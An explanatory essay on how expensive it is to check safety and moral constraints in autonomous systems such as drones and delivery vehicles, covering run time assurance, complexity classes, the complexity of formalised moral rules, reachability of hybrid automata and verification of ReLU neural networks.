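# The computational cost of checking safety constraints in autonomous systems, and what to do when a check is too slow

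## Autonomous decisions, safety constraints and the deadline for checking them

An autonomous decision system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, and software agents that send email or change files on a user's behalf. The builders of such a system set constraints, which are conditions that every permitted decision must meet, such as "never enter a junction on a red light". Most constraints come from safety engineering or law, but designers can also write moral rules as constraints.

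To enforce a constraint, the system has to check its decisions against it, which takes computing time. The amount depends on the constraint. Comparing the current speed with a speed limit takes one subtraction. Establishing that a planned turn cannot end in a collision, whatever the cyclist on the left does next, requires reasoning about a very large number of possible futures. If the vehicle does nothing new during the check, it continues on its present course, which is also a decision. Every such check therefore has a deadline, the latest moment when its result is still useful.

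### Propose, check and fall back

A common design has three parts. A planner proposes an action. A runtime check accepts or rejects the proposal while the system is operating, before the action takes effect. A fallback, which may be a single action or a separate controller, takes over when the check rejects the proposal or cannot finish in time. Engineers call this design run time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial, describes it as a safety filter between the main controller and the physical machine.

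*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes a concrete version for drones. An advanced controller flies the drone and aims for performance, but nobody has proved it safe. A safe controller performs less well, but its designers must prove in advance that it keeps the drone inside a safe region. A decision module samples the drone's state at a fixed interval, Δ, and checks whether the drone could break the safety rule within the next Δ. If so, the module switches to the safe controller, then hands control back once the drone is comfortably inside the safe region again.

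The module has to look ahead because checking only the present state would be too late. A drone one metre from a wall hasn't yet violated a safety constraint, but if it is flying towards the wall at high speed, no controller can prevent a crash. The module must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent one.

Desai and colleagues explain that advanced controllers are hard to prove safe because they often contain machine-learned or third-party parts, whose complexity makes verification or exhaustive testing "prohibitively expensive". In one of their tests without protection, an off-the-shelf flight controller, the PX4 Autopilot, steered a drone repeatedly round four points. It optimised for time, overshot during fast manoeuvres, and produced some trajectories that ran into obstacles. A controller learned from data, which had to fly a figure of eight, also strayed dangerously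 on some runs. Yet both flew acceptably for most of the mission, which is a good reason to keep the advanced controller and concentrate on proving the check and the fallback correct.

The tutorial distinguishes between interventions that switch to a backup controller, known as the Simplex design, and those that adjust the planner's command to satisfy the constraint. In both cases the safety mechanism is separate from the planner, so engineers can replace the planner without redoing the safety proof. This is very useful in practice because, according to the tutorial, methods for verifying new kinds of controller have historically arrived years to decades after the controllers themselves.

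The guarantee still depends on the assumption by Desai and colleagues that the drone's estimate of its own state is accurate within known bounds. In their case study, there is no wind and every obstacle is stationary and on the map, so the guarantee doesn't cover a crane put up after the map was made.

### Verification, testing and monitoring

Verification means proving that a decision or controller meets a constraint in every case that a stated model allows. Testing means running the system on chosen cases and looking for failures. A thousand test drives without a failure don't show that the next one will be safe if it differs from them in a way that matters. A proof covers every drive the model describes, including drives nobody thought of, but nothing outside the model. Monitoring means watching only the run in progress and reporting departures from the constraint. A monitor that doesn't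 predict can report a collision only once it occurs. A runtime check has to predict, because its purpose is to stop an unsafe decision before it violates the constraint.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda for vehicles and robots that contain large AI models. It recommends that engineers combine these kinds of evidence. The paper notes that formal verification scales very poorly when engineers apply it directly to large models, and warns that a strong benchmark score for one component does not establish that the whole machine stays within its limits. It advises engineers to concentrate proofs on components whose correct behaviour they can write down, and to rely on tests and runtime enforcement for the others.

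When a check is done matters as much as what kind of check it is. Before deployment, a computer can spend a week on a proof, but the proof has to cover every situation the vehicle may meet. A check during operation only has to cover the current situation, though it may have just a tenth of a second. In the drone design, the proof about the safe controller is completed before the flight, and the decision module uses the result in the air, which leaves it much less to check.

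### The three answers of a check

A check is sound if it never passes a decision that breaks the constraint, given its model of the world. A sound check that assumes dry asphalt can still pass a manoeuvre that causes a skid on ice.

Soundness alone is also easy to achieve, since a check that rejects every decision is sound. Designers usually end up with a conservative check, which is sound but also rejects some safe decisions. For example, a check might treat a cyclist as a disc covering every point she could reach in the next two seconds. This takes little computation and accounts for every move she could make in that time, but it also blocks manoeuvres that would have passed her safely. Rejecting a safe decision is called a false alarm, and accepting one that breaks the constraint is called a missed violation. Buyers and regulators need to know the rates of both, because a designer can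 drive either rate to zero by letting the other rise.

When a check has a deadline, it may have returned "safe", "unsafe" or nothing by the time the system must act. It may have returned nothing because the computation is still running, or because it lacks information it needs, for instance when fog obscures a camera's view. Zheng and colleagues recommend that components explicitly report "unknown" in such cases, so that the rest of the system does not treat a doubtful reading as fact.

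"No answer yet" carries no verdict about the decision, so somebody has to choose what the system does with it. The choice determines which kind of error follows:

| Answer at the deadline | The decision is in fact safe | The decision in fact breaks the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Correct acceptance | Missed violation |
| Unsafe | False alarm | Correct rejection |
| No answer yet | False alarm, if the policy is to reject | Missed violation, if the policy is to accept |

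A system that accepts unchecked decisions loses soundness, even if engineers have proved the check itself correct. Rejecting such decisions preserves soundness but adds false alarms, and it works only if a fallback is ready and safe to use without a new check. Otherwise the system faces the same problem again with less time left. A designer might also let the check continue while the system carries on with a previously accepted action, but only for the period that acceptance covers.

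Designers have to decide before deployment what the system will do when a safety check is too slow. A check has to consider more road users at a crowded junction than on an empty road, so late answers will probably be most common where a mistake would do the most harm.

### How hard a check can be

Faster computers and better code help a check meet its deadline, but some problems appear to be hard for any program. Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, sorts problems by how the computation needed to solve them grows with the size of the input.

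To introduce the main classes, suppose a vehicle has n on-off settings, such as whether the motor is on and whether the ramp is down. Its designers have written interlock rules such as "the motor is off, or the door is shut, or an attendant is on board", each with up to three ways to comply. The hazard is that the motor runs while the ramp is down.

- P contains the yes-or-no questions that some program can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the running time stays below a fixed power of the input size. "Does this particular combination of settings obey every rule?" is in P. A program goes down the list once.
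- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. "Is there any combination that obeys every rule and still produces the hazard?" is in NP. There are 2ⁿ combinations to search, but if someone points to a dangerous one, confirming it is quick.
- Co-NP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof. "Do the rules exclude the hazard altogether?" is in co-NP, since one dangerous combination refutes it.
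- PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Let the software change the settings step by step, and ask whether it can ever get from its starting combination to a hazardous one. The route may be exponentially long, so that even a "yes" may have no short proof.
- An undecidable question is one that no program answers correctly for every input, with any amount of time. If the vehicle's software may use unlimited memory, "can it ever reach the hazard?" becomes undecidable.

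Safety claims often have the co-NP form, so one counterexample is enough to show that a design is unsafe. A search may find a counterexample early, but to show that the design is safe, it has to account for every combination.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP itself. The search for a dangerous combination is NP-complete because it is a version of Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the standard example of an NP-complete problem. PSPACE-hardness and PSPACE-completeness are defined the same way.

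The time needed to try every combination of settings grows exponentially with the number of settings. A computer that tries a million combinations a second gets through all 65,536 combinations of 16 two-valued settings in under a tenth of a second. With 30 settings it needs about 18 minutes, and with 60 it needs more than 36,000 years.

However, these figures are for the crudest method, and the complexity classes describe how the work grows for the hardest inputs of each size. Working SAT solvers skip most combinations and often finish quickly on problems with far more than 60 settings. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow argues in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that even if NP-complete problems have no efficient general method, solvers may do perfectly well on the cases people care about. An NP-hard check can therefore still be worth using,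 but its average running time is not a safe guide, because a hard input can still turn up on the road. A check in P can also miss a 100 ms deadline, for example if its running time grows with the cube of the input size.

### Where P versus NP stands

The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. If it were, every problem in co-NP would be in P as well, and many safety proofs would take little computation, at least in theory. The question is still open as of early December 2026, although AI systems have settled a number of famous problems this year. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, Fortnow ranks P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics.

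In October OpenAI announced a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis held that, for some constant c above zero, every method for SAT with three options per rule needs at least 2 to the power cn steps. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an algorithm whose exponent grows like n log log n / √(log n), slightly more slowly than n, so its running time is still far more than polynomial. The algorithm also gives no improvement for some other NP-complete problems, including the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. Fortnow expects no practical gain either, and in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) he predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that today's solvers use. If an older paper on verification derives a minimum running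 time from the exponential-time hypothesis, the derivation no longer supports the claim, though the claim may still be true.

Then on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Both proofs show that the permanent, a formula on an n × n table of numbers, cannot be computed by any polynomial-size sequence of additions and multiplications alone. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this does not settle P versus NP, because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply.

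Specialists disagree more about when the P versus NP question will be answered than about what the answer will be. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by human or machine. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. The next day he wrote that he felt a proof was "not far". Basu and Sabin (2026) quote that remark in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, an account for general readers, and add that even a proof of P = NP would not necessarily supply a method fast enough to use. For someone designing a check today, it is sensible to assume that hard worst cases exist and that a deadline will sometimes pass without an answer.

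### The delivery vehicle

The worked example from here on is a delivery vehicle on city streets. It travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h), can brake at 6 m/s², and makes a new decision every 100 ms.

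## How the wording of a moral or legal rule sets the cost of checking it

Suppose the operator of the delivery vehicle wants it to do no harm. An engineer might write this as "never take an action on the forbidden list", as "never follow a plan that causes harm", or as "never let a harm happen that another plan would have avoided". These similar-sounding rules take vastly different amounts of computation to check. A program can check a plan against the forbidden list by reading through it once, but to check for avoidable harm, it may have to search through everything the vehicle could have done instead.

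### Six tests of the same plan

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019), Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel wrote six moral rules as precise tests that a finished plan passes or fails, then classified the tests by worst-case complexity. They judged whole plans because judging each action alone can give the wrong answer. For example, a utilitarian, who holds that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, would, judging this way, have to reject any action that makes things temporarily worse, even if it is a necessary step towards a much better outcome.

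In this model, a state is a list of facts such as "the lever points left". An action has preconditions and effects on the facts, and a plan is a sequence of actions. Some events happen on their own at fixed times. The modeller gives every action and fact a moral value, which is negative for bad, zero for neutral and positive for good. The value of a state is the sum of the values of its facts.

Their main example is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. The five count for +5 if they live and −5 if they die, and the one man counts for +1 or −1. Pulling the lever leads to a state worth 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing leads to a state worth −5 + 1 = −4. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man onto the track, which kills him. The totals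 are the same, but the modellers also gave the act of pushing a value of −1.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Pull the lever | Push the man | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | none of its actions has a negative value | Yes | No | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm | every harm in its final state remains, whichever of its actions one leaves out | Yes for doing nothing, no for pulling | No | Co-NP-complete |
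| No instrumental harm | no harm in its final state is a means to the goal | Yes | No | Co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | it passes the deontological and no-instrumental-harm tests, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, and the final state has a positive value | Yes | No | Co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian | no reachable state has a higher value than its final state | Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
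| Asimovian | no other plan avoids any of the harms in its final state | No | No | PSPACE-complete |

Deontology judges acts by duties and prohibitions instead of outcomes, so a program only has to check whether any action in a plan has a negative value. To test whether a death is a means to the goal, a program removes the death from the plan's effects and checks whether the goal still comes about. In the trolley problem, diverting the trolley saves the five even if the man on the side track survives, but pushing the large man saves them only if he lands on the track.

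The Asimovian test is named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. In both trolley cases, the test forbids every plan, including doing nothing, because each plan leads to a death that another plan would have avoided. A system with this rule would therefore need a fallback even if it had unlimited computing time.

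The harm tests all check only the final state, so a plan that injures someone and then heals them can pass the do-no-harm test unless the modeller adds a fact that becomes true at the injury and stays true.

### The cost of asking what would have happened otherwise

Under the do-no-harm test, a plan causes a harm if leaving out some part of the plan would have prevented the harm. In general, the program has to consider leaving out every combination of actions, because checking one action at a time can miss a harm. Suppose a robot puts two crates in front of a fire door, and either crate alone would block it. The door is still blocked if only one crate is left out, so the program finds that the plan caused the harm only when it considers leaving out both.

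A plan of n actions has 2ⁿ sub-plans, since the program can keep or drop each action. At a million sub-plans a second, checking them all takes about 1 ms for 10 actions, 18 minutes for 30 (the same as for 30 on-off settings), and 36 years for 50.

The delivery vehicle makes ten decisions a second and takes 2.5 seconds to stop from 15 m/s. A plan that covers a full stop therefore has 25 actions and about 33.6 million sub-plans. Checking them all would take 34 seconds, but the vehicle has only 100 ms for each decision. A computer a thousand times as fast would raise the longest plan the vehicle can check in time from 16 actions to 26.

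A cleverer program can skip many sub-plans, but Lindner and colleagues proved that no program is fast on every plan unless P = NP. Their proof disguises a SAT problem as a plan. Take a set of interlock rules over some on-off settings, all of them off at the start, and build this plan:

1. For each setting, an action switches it on.
2. For each rule, an action ticks the rule if the current settings obey it.
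3. An action turns on an alarm if every rule has a tick.
4. A last action turns the alarm off.

Now count "the alarm is off" as the harm. The full plan always ends in harm, because of its last action. To avoid the harm, a sub-plan must leave out that action and must also have turned the alarm on, which takes a combination of settings that obeys every rule. By leaving out some of the switching actions, one can produce any combination. The plan therefore fails the do-no-harm test exactly when the SAT problem has a solution. (The published proof has the alarm action setting the alarm to "off", evidently a misprint.)

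The test is in co-NP because any plan that fails it has a short proof of failure: a sub-plan that avoids the harm. The argument for instrumental harm is very similar, with deleted effects in place of deleted actions. Double effect is just as hard to check because it includes the instrumental-harm test, though its other conditions are quick to check.

A rule-writer could limit how many actions the rule considers leaving out at once. With a limit of three, a 50-action plan has only 20,876 sub-plans, which take about 21 ms to check. But this limit leaves a serious gap for vehicles, because drifting into a cyclist's path might take ten small steering actions, and leaving out three of them might not prevent the collision.

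### The cost of comparing a plan with every alternative

The utilitarian test compares a plan's final state with every state the system could have reached by any plan, so it takes a lot of computation even when the plan is very short. In their proof, Lindner and colleagues start from an ordinary planning problem, such as whether a warehouse robot can get a certain pallet out of a crowded store. Such problems are PSPACE-complete.

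Suppose a robot's planning problem is to find out whether it can get a pallet out. Give everything in the problem a moral value of zero, then add two facts worth 1 each. The robot can make the first fact true at any time by pressing a button, but it can make the second true only after getting the pallet out. The plan "press the button" therefore ends in a state worth 1. Under a rule that forbids a plan when a better outcome is reachable, this plan is impermissible exactly when the robot can get the pallet out and so reach a state worth 2. Judging this one-action plan therefore requires solving the original planning problem. A do-no-harm test of the same plan would need to compare only two sub-plans.

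To apply the Asimovian test, a program has to run a planner for each harm in the final state to check whether any plan would have avoided it. The worst-case complexity is the same.

A rule takes much less computation to check if it names the alternatives to compare. Grandi, Lorini and Parker, in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, describe agents that share a ranked list of values. They write the values in linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. "Never enter a junction on a red light" is easy to express this way. Deciding which of two plans does better on the ranked values takes polynomial time if the actions of everyone involved are fixed, whereas deciding that no better plan exists is PSPACE-complete.

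On a street, the vehicle controls only its own actions. Grandi and colleagues prove that in such settings even comparing two plans is PSPACE-complete, whether the agent compares their best possible outcomes or their worst. Deciding whether the agent would be to blame for violating a value is equally hard.

They also give an example in which comparing plans by their worst cases doesn't help. A childcare robot hands out toys to two children, and its values require that each child gets a toy, that nobody takes someone else's, and that the shares are equal. Every plan has the same worst case, because one child could block all the robot's moves while the other broke as many rules as possible. A designer who wants protection against other people's actions needs to assume some limit on those actions, or the check may be both slow and uninformative.

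### Where the cost of a cheap rule goes

An earlier analysis by Reynolds (2005), *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, seems to contradict the finding that deontology takes little computation. It placed consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes, in a complexity class equivalent to deontology's. Only hedonism required less computation. In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius report that Reynolds's worst case was exponential time for both theories, and say this conflicts with the results of Lindner and colleagues.

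But the two analyses formalise different problems. Reynolds defines a condition that an action must satisfy under each ethical position, then analyses how long it takes to meet it. Lindner and colleagues start with a finished plan in which every action already has a moral value, and their deontological test only reads those values. The test doesn't include working out that pushing someone off a bridge is wrong, or recognising that a movement of a robot's arm is a push.

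Even when the computation for a check is manageable, the information it needs can be hard to supply. Suppose a rule permits an action only if everyone affected would accept it. Testing n actions against p preferences of each of m people takes n × p × m comparisons, which is manageable, but the program first has to know the preferences. Designers could instead store the right action for every situation, so that the vehicle only has to look it up. If they describe situations by 30 yes-or-no features, the table has more than a billion entries, and somebody has to justify each of them.

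Human law also depends on work that the person following it never sees. A driver can obey a sign banning vehicles from a park because legislators have chosen the rule and courts can decide later whether it covers mobility scooters. A driverless vehicle needs that answer before its deadline. If its designers haven't supplied it, the vehicle has to interpret the rule itself or use its fallback.

Stenseke and Balkenius measured how much computation stored rules can save. They simulated ten situations, each with several possible actions. The consequences of these actions had random values from −40 to +40, which the programs didn't know at first. One program tried every action in a situation, then searched its records for the best one each time the situation came up again. Another accepted any action with a positive value, which was faster but gave worse results. A third searched like the first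 until it had found the best action, then saved it as a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y". It reached the same optimal values as the first program with a twentieth of the resources.

However, that program discovered its rules by trying every action, including the worst. Nobody could let a real vehicle learn this way, because it would have to try manoeuvres that kill cyclists. The simulated consequences also never changed, so an old rule never became wrong. The paper suggests that in a real self-driving car with specialised sensors and extensive training, the ethical part of a decision might take negligible computing time.

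### Whether perfect moral machines are impossible

In the trolley model, the result of every action is known. A real system has to estimate what causes what, often with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show how some events change the probability of others. Computing an exact probability in such a network is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating it to within a guaranteed margin.

Checking a rule is harder when relevant facts are hidden. If a parked van blocks the view of the pavement, the vehicle has to plan for several possible states of the street at once. Finding the best policy under partial observation is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is limited and undecidable when it is not.

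Assuming P ≠ NP, a perfect moral machine is impossible if "perfect" means finding the morally best action for every possible input in polynomial time. Engineers rarely need a machine that meets this standard.

These results concern the hardest inputs. If the events in a Bayesian network form a chain, with each depending only on the one before, exact calculation is easy because the time grows with the number of events times the square of the number of values each can take. But nothing guarantees that events on a real street have such a simple structure, and an engineer who removes arrows to make the network manageable may remove the one that explains an accident. The simplification therefore needs its own evidence.

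Some moral problems are also small. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) tested a planner on the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. Hal may die waiting for a delivery, and Carla may die if he takes hers. The planner weighed these risks under several moral theories at once, such as concern for each person's life and a ban on stealing.

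The problem had 286 combinations of state and time, and a 2020 laptop solved the different versions in 52 to 77 ms on average. That would barely meet the delivery vehicle's deadline, and a crowded junction has far more combinations. Kolker and colleagues expect time and memory to grow exponentially, and recommend their method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

Another response to the impossibility claim is that a good approximation is enough, because morality usually requires people to avoid wrongdoing, not to find the best possible act. But somebody must then decide how far from the best is still acceptable, and no algorithm supplies that threshold. For many safety constraints, the designers have already set one. If the rule is to stay at least 1.5 m from every cyclist, a plan that does so passes, whether or not a better one exists.

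### Moral reasoning with too little time

If a program can't consider everything, its designers have to choose what it ignores. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe this choice with two quantities. Breadth, b, is the number of people or groups the program distinguishes plus the number of interactions between them. Depth, H, is the number of steps ahead it follows the consequences. They propose a simple cost formula:

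cost = αb + βbHᵖ

Here α and β are positive constants and p is at least 1. When a fixed budget is much larger than αb, the greatest depth it allows is roughly proportional to b^(−1/p). Doubling the breadth therefore halves the depth if p is 1 and cuts it by about 30% if p is 2. The formula covers only the work of following one course of action, although the paper acknowledges that choosing among many can multiply that work exponentially.

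A small model of a social network illustrates the danger of a short horizon. The network has two extremists, two moderates and a connector, and a moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. Polarisation spreads along the links, and sanctions cause resentment that fades slowly. Over two steps, sanctioning all three scores better, at −0.088 against −0.297. Over ten steps, resentment builds up and sanctioning only the extremists scores better, at −0.581 against −0.715. This is also the better choice over an unlimited horizon.

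Reducing the breadth can produce the same mistake. If the program treats the extremists and the connector as one group, it has to sanction all of them or none, so it cannot choose the better option however far ahead it looks. Kanwal and colleagues built the model to demonstrate these effects, and it does not show how common they are in practice.

They also interpret familiar ethical theories as ways to use limited computation, and call these interpretations caricatures. Deontology saves time by ruling out options before the search begins. But as the program considers more people and longer horizons, it must satisfy more prohibitions at once, and eventually no permissible action may be left.

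*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) describes a robot that runs out of time while deciding what to do. FROBO is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. The room on the left contains scarce insulin that dozens of diabetics may need, and the room on the right contains an unconscious patient. FROBO can fight the fire in only one of the rooms.

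Under the simple rule "fight fires in rooms where someone is in immediate danger", FROBO goes right, to the patient. Under a utilitarian rule, it must also predict how long the blockade will last. With little time and a small computer, it predicts that the blockade will continue and goes left to save the insulin. A more thorough analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end fairly soon, and that FROBO should have saved the patient first.

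The example shows that a hurried calculation of consequences can be unreliable, but it doesn't show that the rule is better in general. The authors stipulated that the blockade would probably end. If they had stipulated that it probably wouldn't, the hurried calculation would have been right, and obeying the rule might have led to many deaths. They also assume that rules are efficient to apply and consequentialist reasoning is not, though they note that others dispute this.

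They propose giving each moral theory a weight and reducing it where the circumstances make the theory unreliable. For FROBO, they multiply utilitarianism's weight by 0.1 for the insulin room, where the evaluation relies on a doubtful forecast, but leave it unchanged for the patient's room, where the consequences are clear.

A system that weights moral theories differently for different actions can choose an action that every theory ranks lower. Suppose a rule-based theory scores action A at 1 and action B at 0, while utilitarianism scores them at 10 and 9. Both theories rank A higher. But if the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 for A and 0.5 each for B, A's total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 and B's is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, so the system chooses B. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of weighting methods can produce this reversal. They regard it as a variation on Simpson's paradox, in which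 a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and not necessarily as a fault. A manufacturer would still have a hard time explaining such a choice after an accident.

### What a rule-writer can do

Limiting how far ahead a rule applies is often the easiest way to make it faster to check. If the delivery vehicle applies the do-no-harm test to ten actions at a time, it has 1,024 sub-plans to check, which takes about 1 ms. But ten actions cover only one second of driving, and the vehicle needs 2.5 seconds to stop, so the check could pass a plan that makes a collision unavoidable just after that second. Five half-second actions cover the whole stop and have only 32 sub-plans, but the check then ignores what would have happened if the vehicle had braked or steered for only part of a half-second.

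A utilitarian rule compares a plan with its alternatives, so the horizon has to limit both. With five options at each step, there are 3,125 possible plans over five steps and nearly 10 million over ten.

A fixed list of forbidden acts takes even less computation to check, but it can miss harm that comes from a combination of permitted acts, like the two crates at the fire door. It also handles exceptions badly. Szabo and Modgil discuss a rule that bans vehicles from a park and so keeps out an ambulance that has come for an injured person. They point out that programs can apply rules with exceptions in linear time if the rules are written in propositional defeasible logic, where a more specific rule can override a general one. However, the rule-writer still has to think of each exception in advance.

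The number of people a rule covers also affects how much computation the check takes. If each of 12 road users may slow down, speed up or carry on, there are 531,441 possible combinations of moves in a single step. Covering only the nearest four reduces this to 81, but leaves out the fifth-nearest, who may be a child about to run into the road.

It is usually better to keep all 12 road users and check the vehicle's plan against each one separately, which takes 36 comparisons. Separate checks lose no information about collisions with the vehicle as long as the road users move independently. They do miss chain reactions, such as a cyclist who swerves round a pedestrian and into the vehicle's path.

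Finally, a rule can name the plan that a proposal must be compared with. Checking that a proposal is "at least as safe as braking to a stop in the lane" takes one comparison instead of the search that "as safe as possible" requires. The comparison is quick once the movements of other road users have been predicted. However, the rule would let the vehicle brake when swerving would have been safer, because it doesn't require the vehicle to consider swerving.

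## How hard it is to verify physical motion and neural networks

Once designers have settled the wording of a rule, they need to estimate how long a check will take on their system. The plans in the previous section changed lists of yes-or-no facts. A delivery vehicle is harder to verify because it also has a position and a speed, which vary continuously, and its software probably contains neural networks.

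### Reachability

Most safety questions about motion are about reachability, which is whether the system can get from its present state to a forbidden one. A state is the set of numbers that determine what can happen next, such as position, heading and speed. A reachability method computes every state the system can enter under the model and checks whether any are forbidden.

Suppose the delivery vehicle brakes from 15 m/s for a van parked 20 m ahead. In a simulation with the normal braking of 6 m/s², it stops after 18.75 m. But if a wet road could reduce the braking to 5 m/s², the stopping distance could range from 18.75 to 22.5 m, so the vehicle could hit the van. A tester would discover this only by trying a low enough braking value. A real vehicle also has many uncertain quantities, which may be dangerous only in combination.

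The exact set of reachable states usually has a complicated shape, so tools enclose it in a simpler one, such as a box. If the box contains no forbidden state, the vehicle is safe. If it does contain one, the vehicle may still be safe, because the forbidden state may lie in a part of the box that the vehicle cannot reach, so the check is sound but conservative.

### Motion that no program can check in general

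Vehicles also switch between modes, such as cruising, braking and standing still. A hybrid automaton is a model that combines modes with continuous motion. Each mode has its own equations for how the variables change, and conditions on the variables determine when the system may switch to another mode.

In 1995 Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya proved that reachability is undecidable for hybrid automata in general. This is because a continuous variable can store unlimited information. For example, the value 1/2ⁿ can stand for the whole number n, and suitable mode changes can halve or double it. A hybrid automaton can therefore simulate any computer program, and no method can predict for every program whether it will reach a given line. The problem is undecidable even for automata with only a few clocks and one stopwatch, which is a clock that the model can pause.

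The same paper identified a large class of automata, called "initialised rectangular" automata, for which reachability is decidable, though PSPACE-complete. Within each mode, each variable changes at a rate between fixed limits that don't depend on the other variables. Whenever a mode change alters those limits, the model must reset the variable. Timed automata, in which every variable is a clock, belong to this class.

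The delivery vehicle does not fit easily into the decidable class, because its position changes at a rate set by another variable, its speed. An engineer could instead let the position change at any rate between 0 and 15 m/s in every mode. That model is decidable, but it allows a 2.5-second stop to cover any distance up to 37.5 m, when the true figure is 18.75 m. Splitting the speed into three bands of 5 m/s narrows the range to between 12.5 and 25 m. However, the decidability result then no longer applies, because the limits on the position's rate differ from band to band and the model can't reset the vehicle's position.

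Engineers usually avoid this problem by limiting how far ahead they check. If they limit the number of mode changes, the three-band model becomes a finite list of linear inequalities, which a program can solve. For motion with more complicated equations, tools compute enclosing sets over a fixed period. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) describes a friendly competition that year among six such tools on seven benchmark problems.

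A decidable problem can still take far too long to solve. Gu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *CommonUppRoad*, converted road scenarios into timed automata and used the tool UPPAAL to search for every safe action in every reachable state. The computing time grew exponentially as they lengthened the horizon. Having a program learn plans from random simulations took less time, but the plans had no safety guarantee until UPPAAL verified them, and the program had to learn again after each failed verification.

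### The cost of each extra dimension

Reachability methods can also work backwards from the forbidden states, to find every state in which a collision is no longer avoidable. Hamilton-Jacobi methods do this on a grid that covers all the states. In a simplified form, each grid point x starts with a margin l(x), which is the distance to a collision and is negative if a collision has already happened. The program then repeatedly updates a value V at every point:

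V(x) = min( l(x), max over the vehicle's actions of min over the others' actions of V(next state) )

Once the updates cover the whole horizon, V(x) is the margin the vehicle can guarantee throughout it when starting from state x, whatever the others do. Where V is negative, the others can force a collision. The vehicle can store V and look up the value for its current state while driving.

The difficulty is the size of the grid. With 100 points per dimension, three dimensions need a million cells and six need a trillion. At 8 bytes a cell, those grids take up 8 megabytes and 8 terabytes. A delivery vehicle and one cyclist already need six dimensions: two for their relative position, two for their headings and two for their speeds. A computer that updates a billion cells a second would take about 17 minutes for each time step, and seven hours for the 25 steps of a full stop. A second cyclist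 adds four dimensions, so the grid would have 10²⁰ cells and each step would take more than 3,000 years.

A coarser grid takes much less computation, but it loses detail. With 20 points per dimension, six dimensions need only 64 million cells. But if the grid covers 100 m of street, the points are about 5 m apart, which is too coarse to check a 1.5 m clearance from a cyclist. Any grid also introduces error between its points, so designers have to add a safety margin.

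Another option is to compute a separate grid for each cyclist. Separate checks are enough to verify one fixed plan if the road users move independently, but they are not enough to show that a safe plan exists. The vehicle may be able to avoid either cyclist alone, but only by swerving towards the other.

### Why neural networks are hard to verify

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive (the unit is on) or zero otherwise (the unit is off). For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and linear programming can check in polynomial time whether any input with that pattern produces a forbidden output. But a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

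Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete. The proof turns a SAT problem into a network. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give a version that works as follows for the interlock rules from earlier:

1. Each on-off setting becomes an input between 0 and 1.
2. Each rule becomes one unit. For "the motor is off, or the door is shut, or an attendant is on board", the unit computes ReLU(m − d − a), where m, d and a are 1 if the motor is on, the door is shut and an attendant is present. Its output is 1 if the settings break the rule and 0 if they obey it.
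3. For each input x, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. This excludes half-open doors.

Some input makes all these values zero exactly when the SAT problem has a solution, so verifying ReLU networks is at least as hard as SAT. Manino and colleagues devised the third step, which corrected the 2017 proof. The corresponding condition in that proof holds for every x from 0 to 1, when it should hold only at 0 and 1.

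### Bounding and branching

In practice, verifiers can rule out most patterns without examining them. They first compute bounds on what each unit can output. Montazeri and Siami (2025), in *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, write out the simplest method. If a unit's inputs lie within a distance r of a central value c, its weighted sum lies between

w·c + b − |w|·r and w·c + b + |w|·r

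where w stands for the weights and b for a constant. Replacing any negative bound by zero gives the bounds on the output, which become the input bounds for the next layer. One pass through the network takes little more computation than running it a few times.

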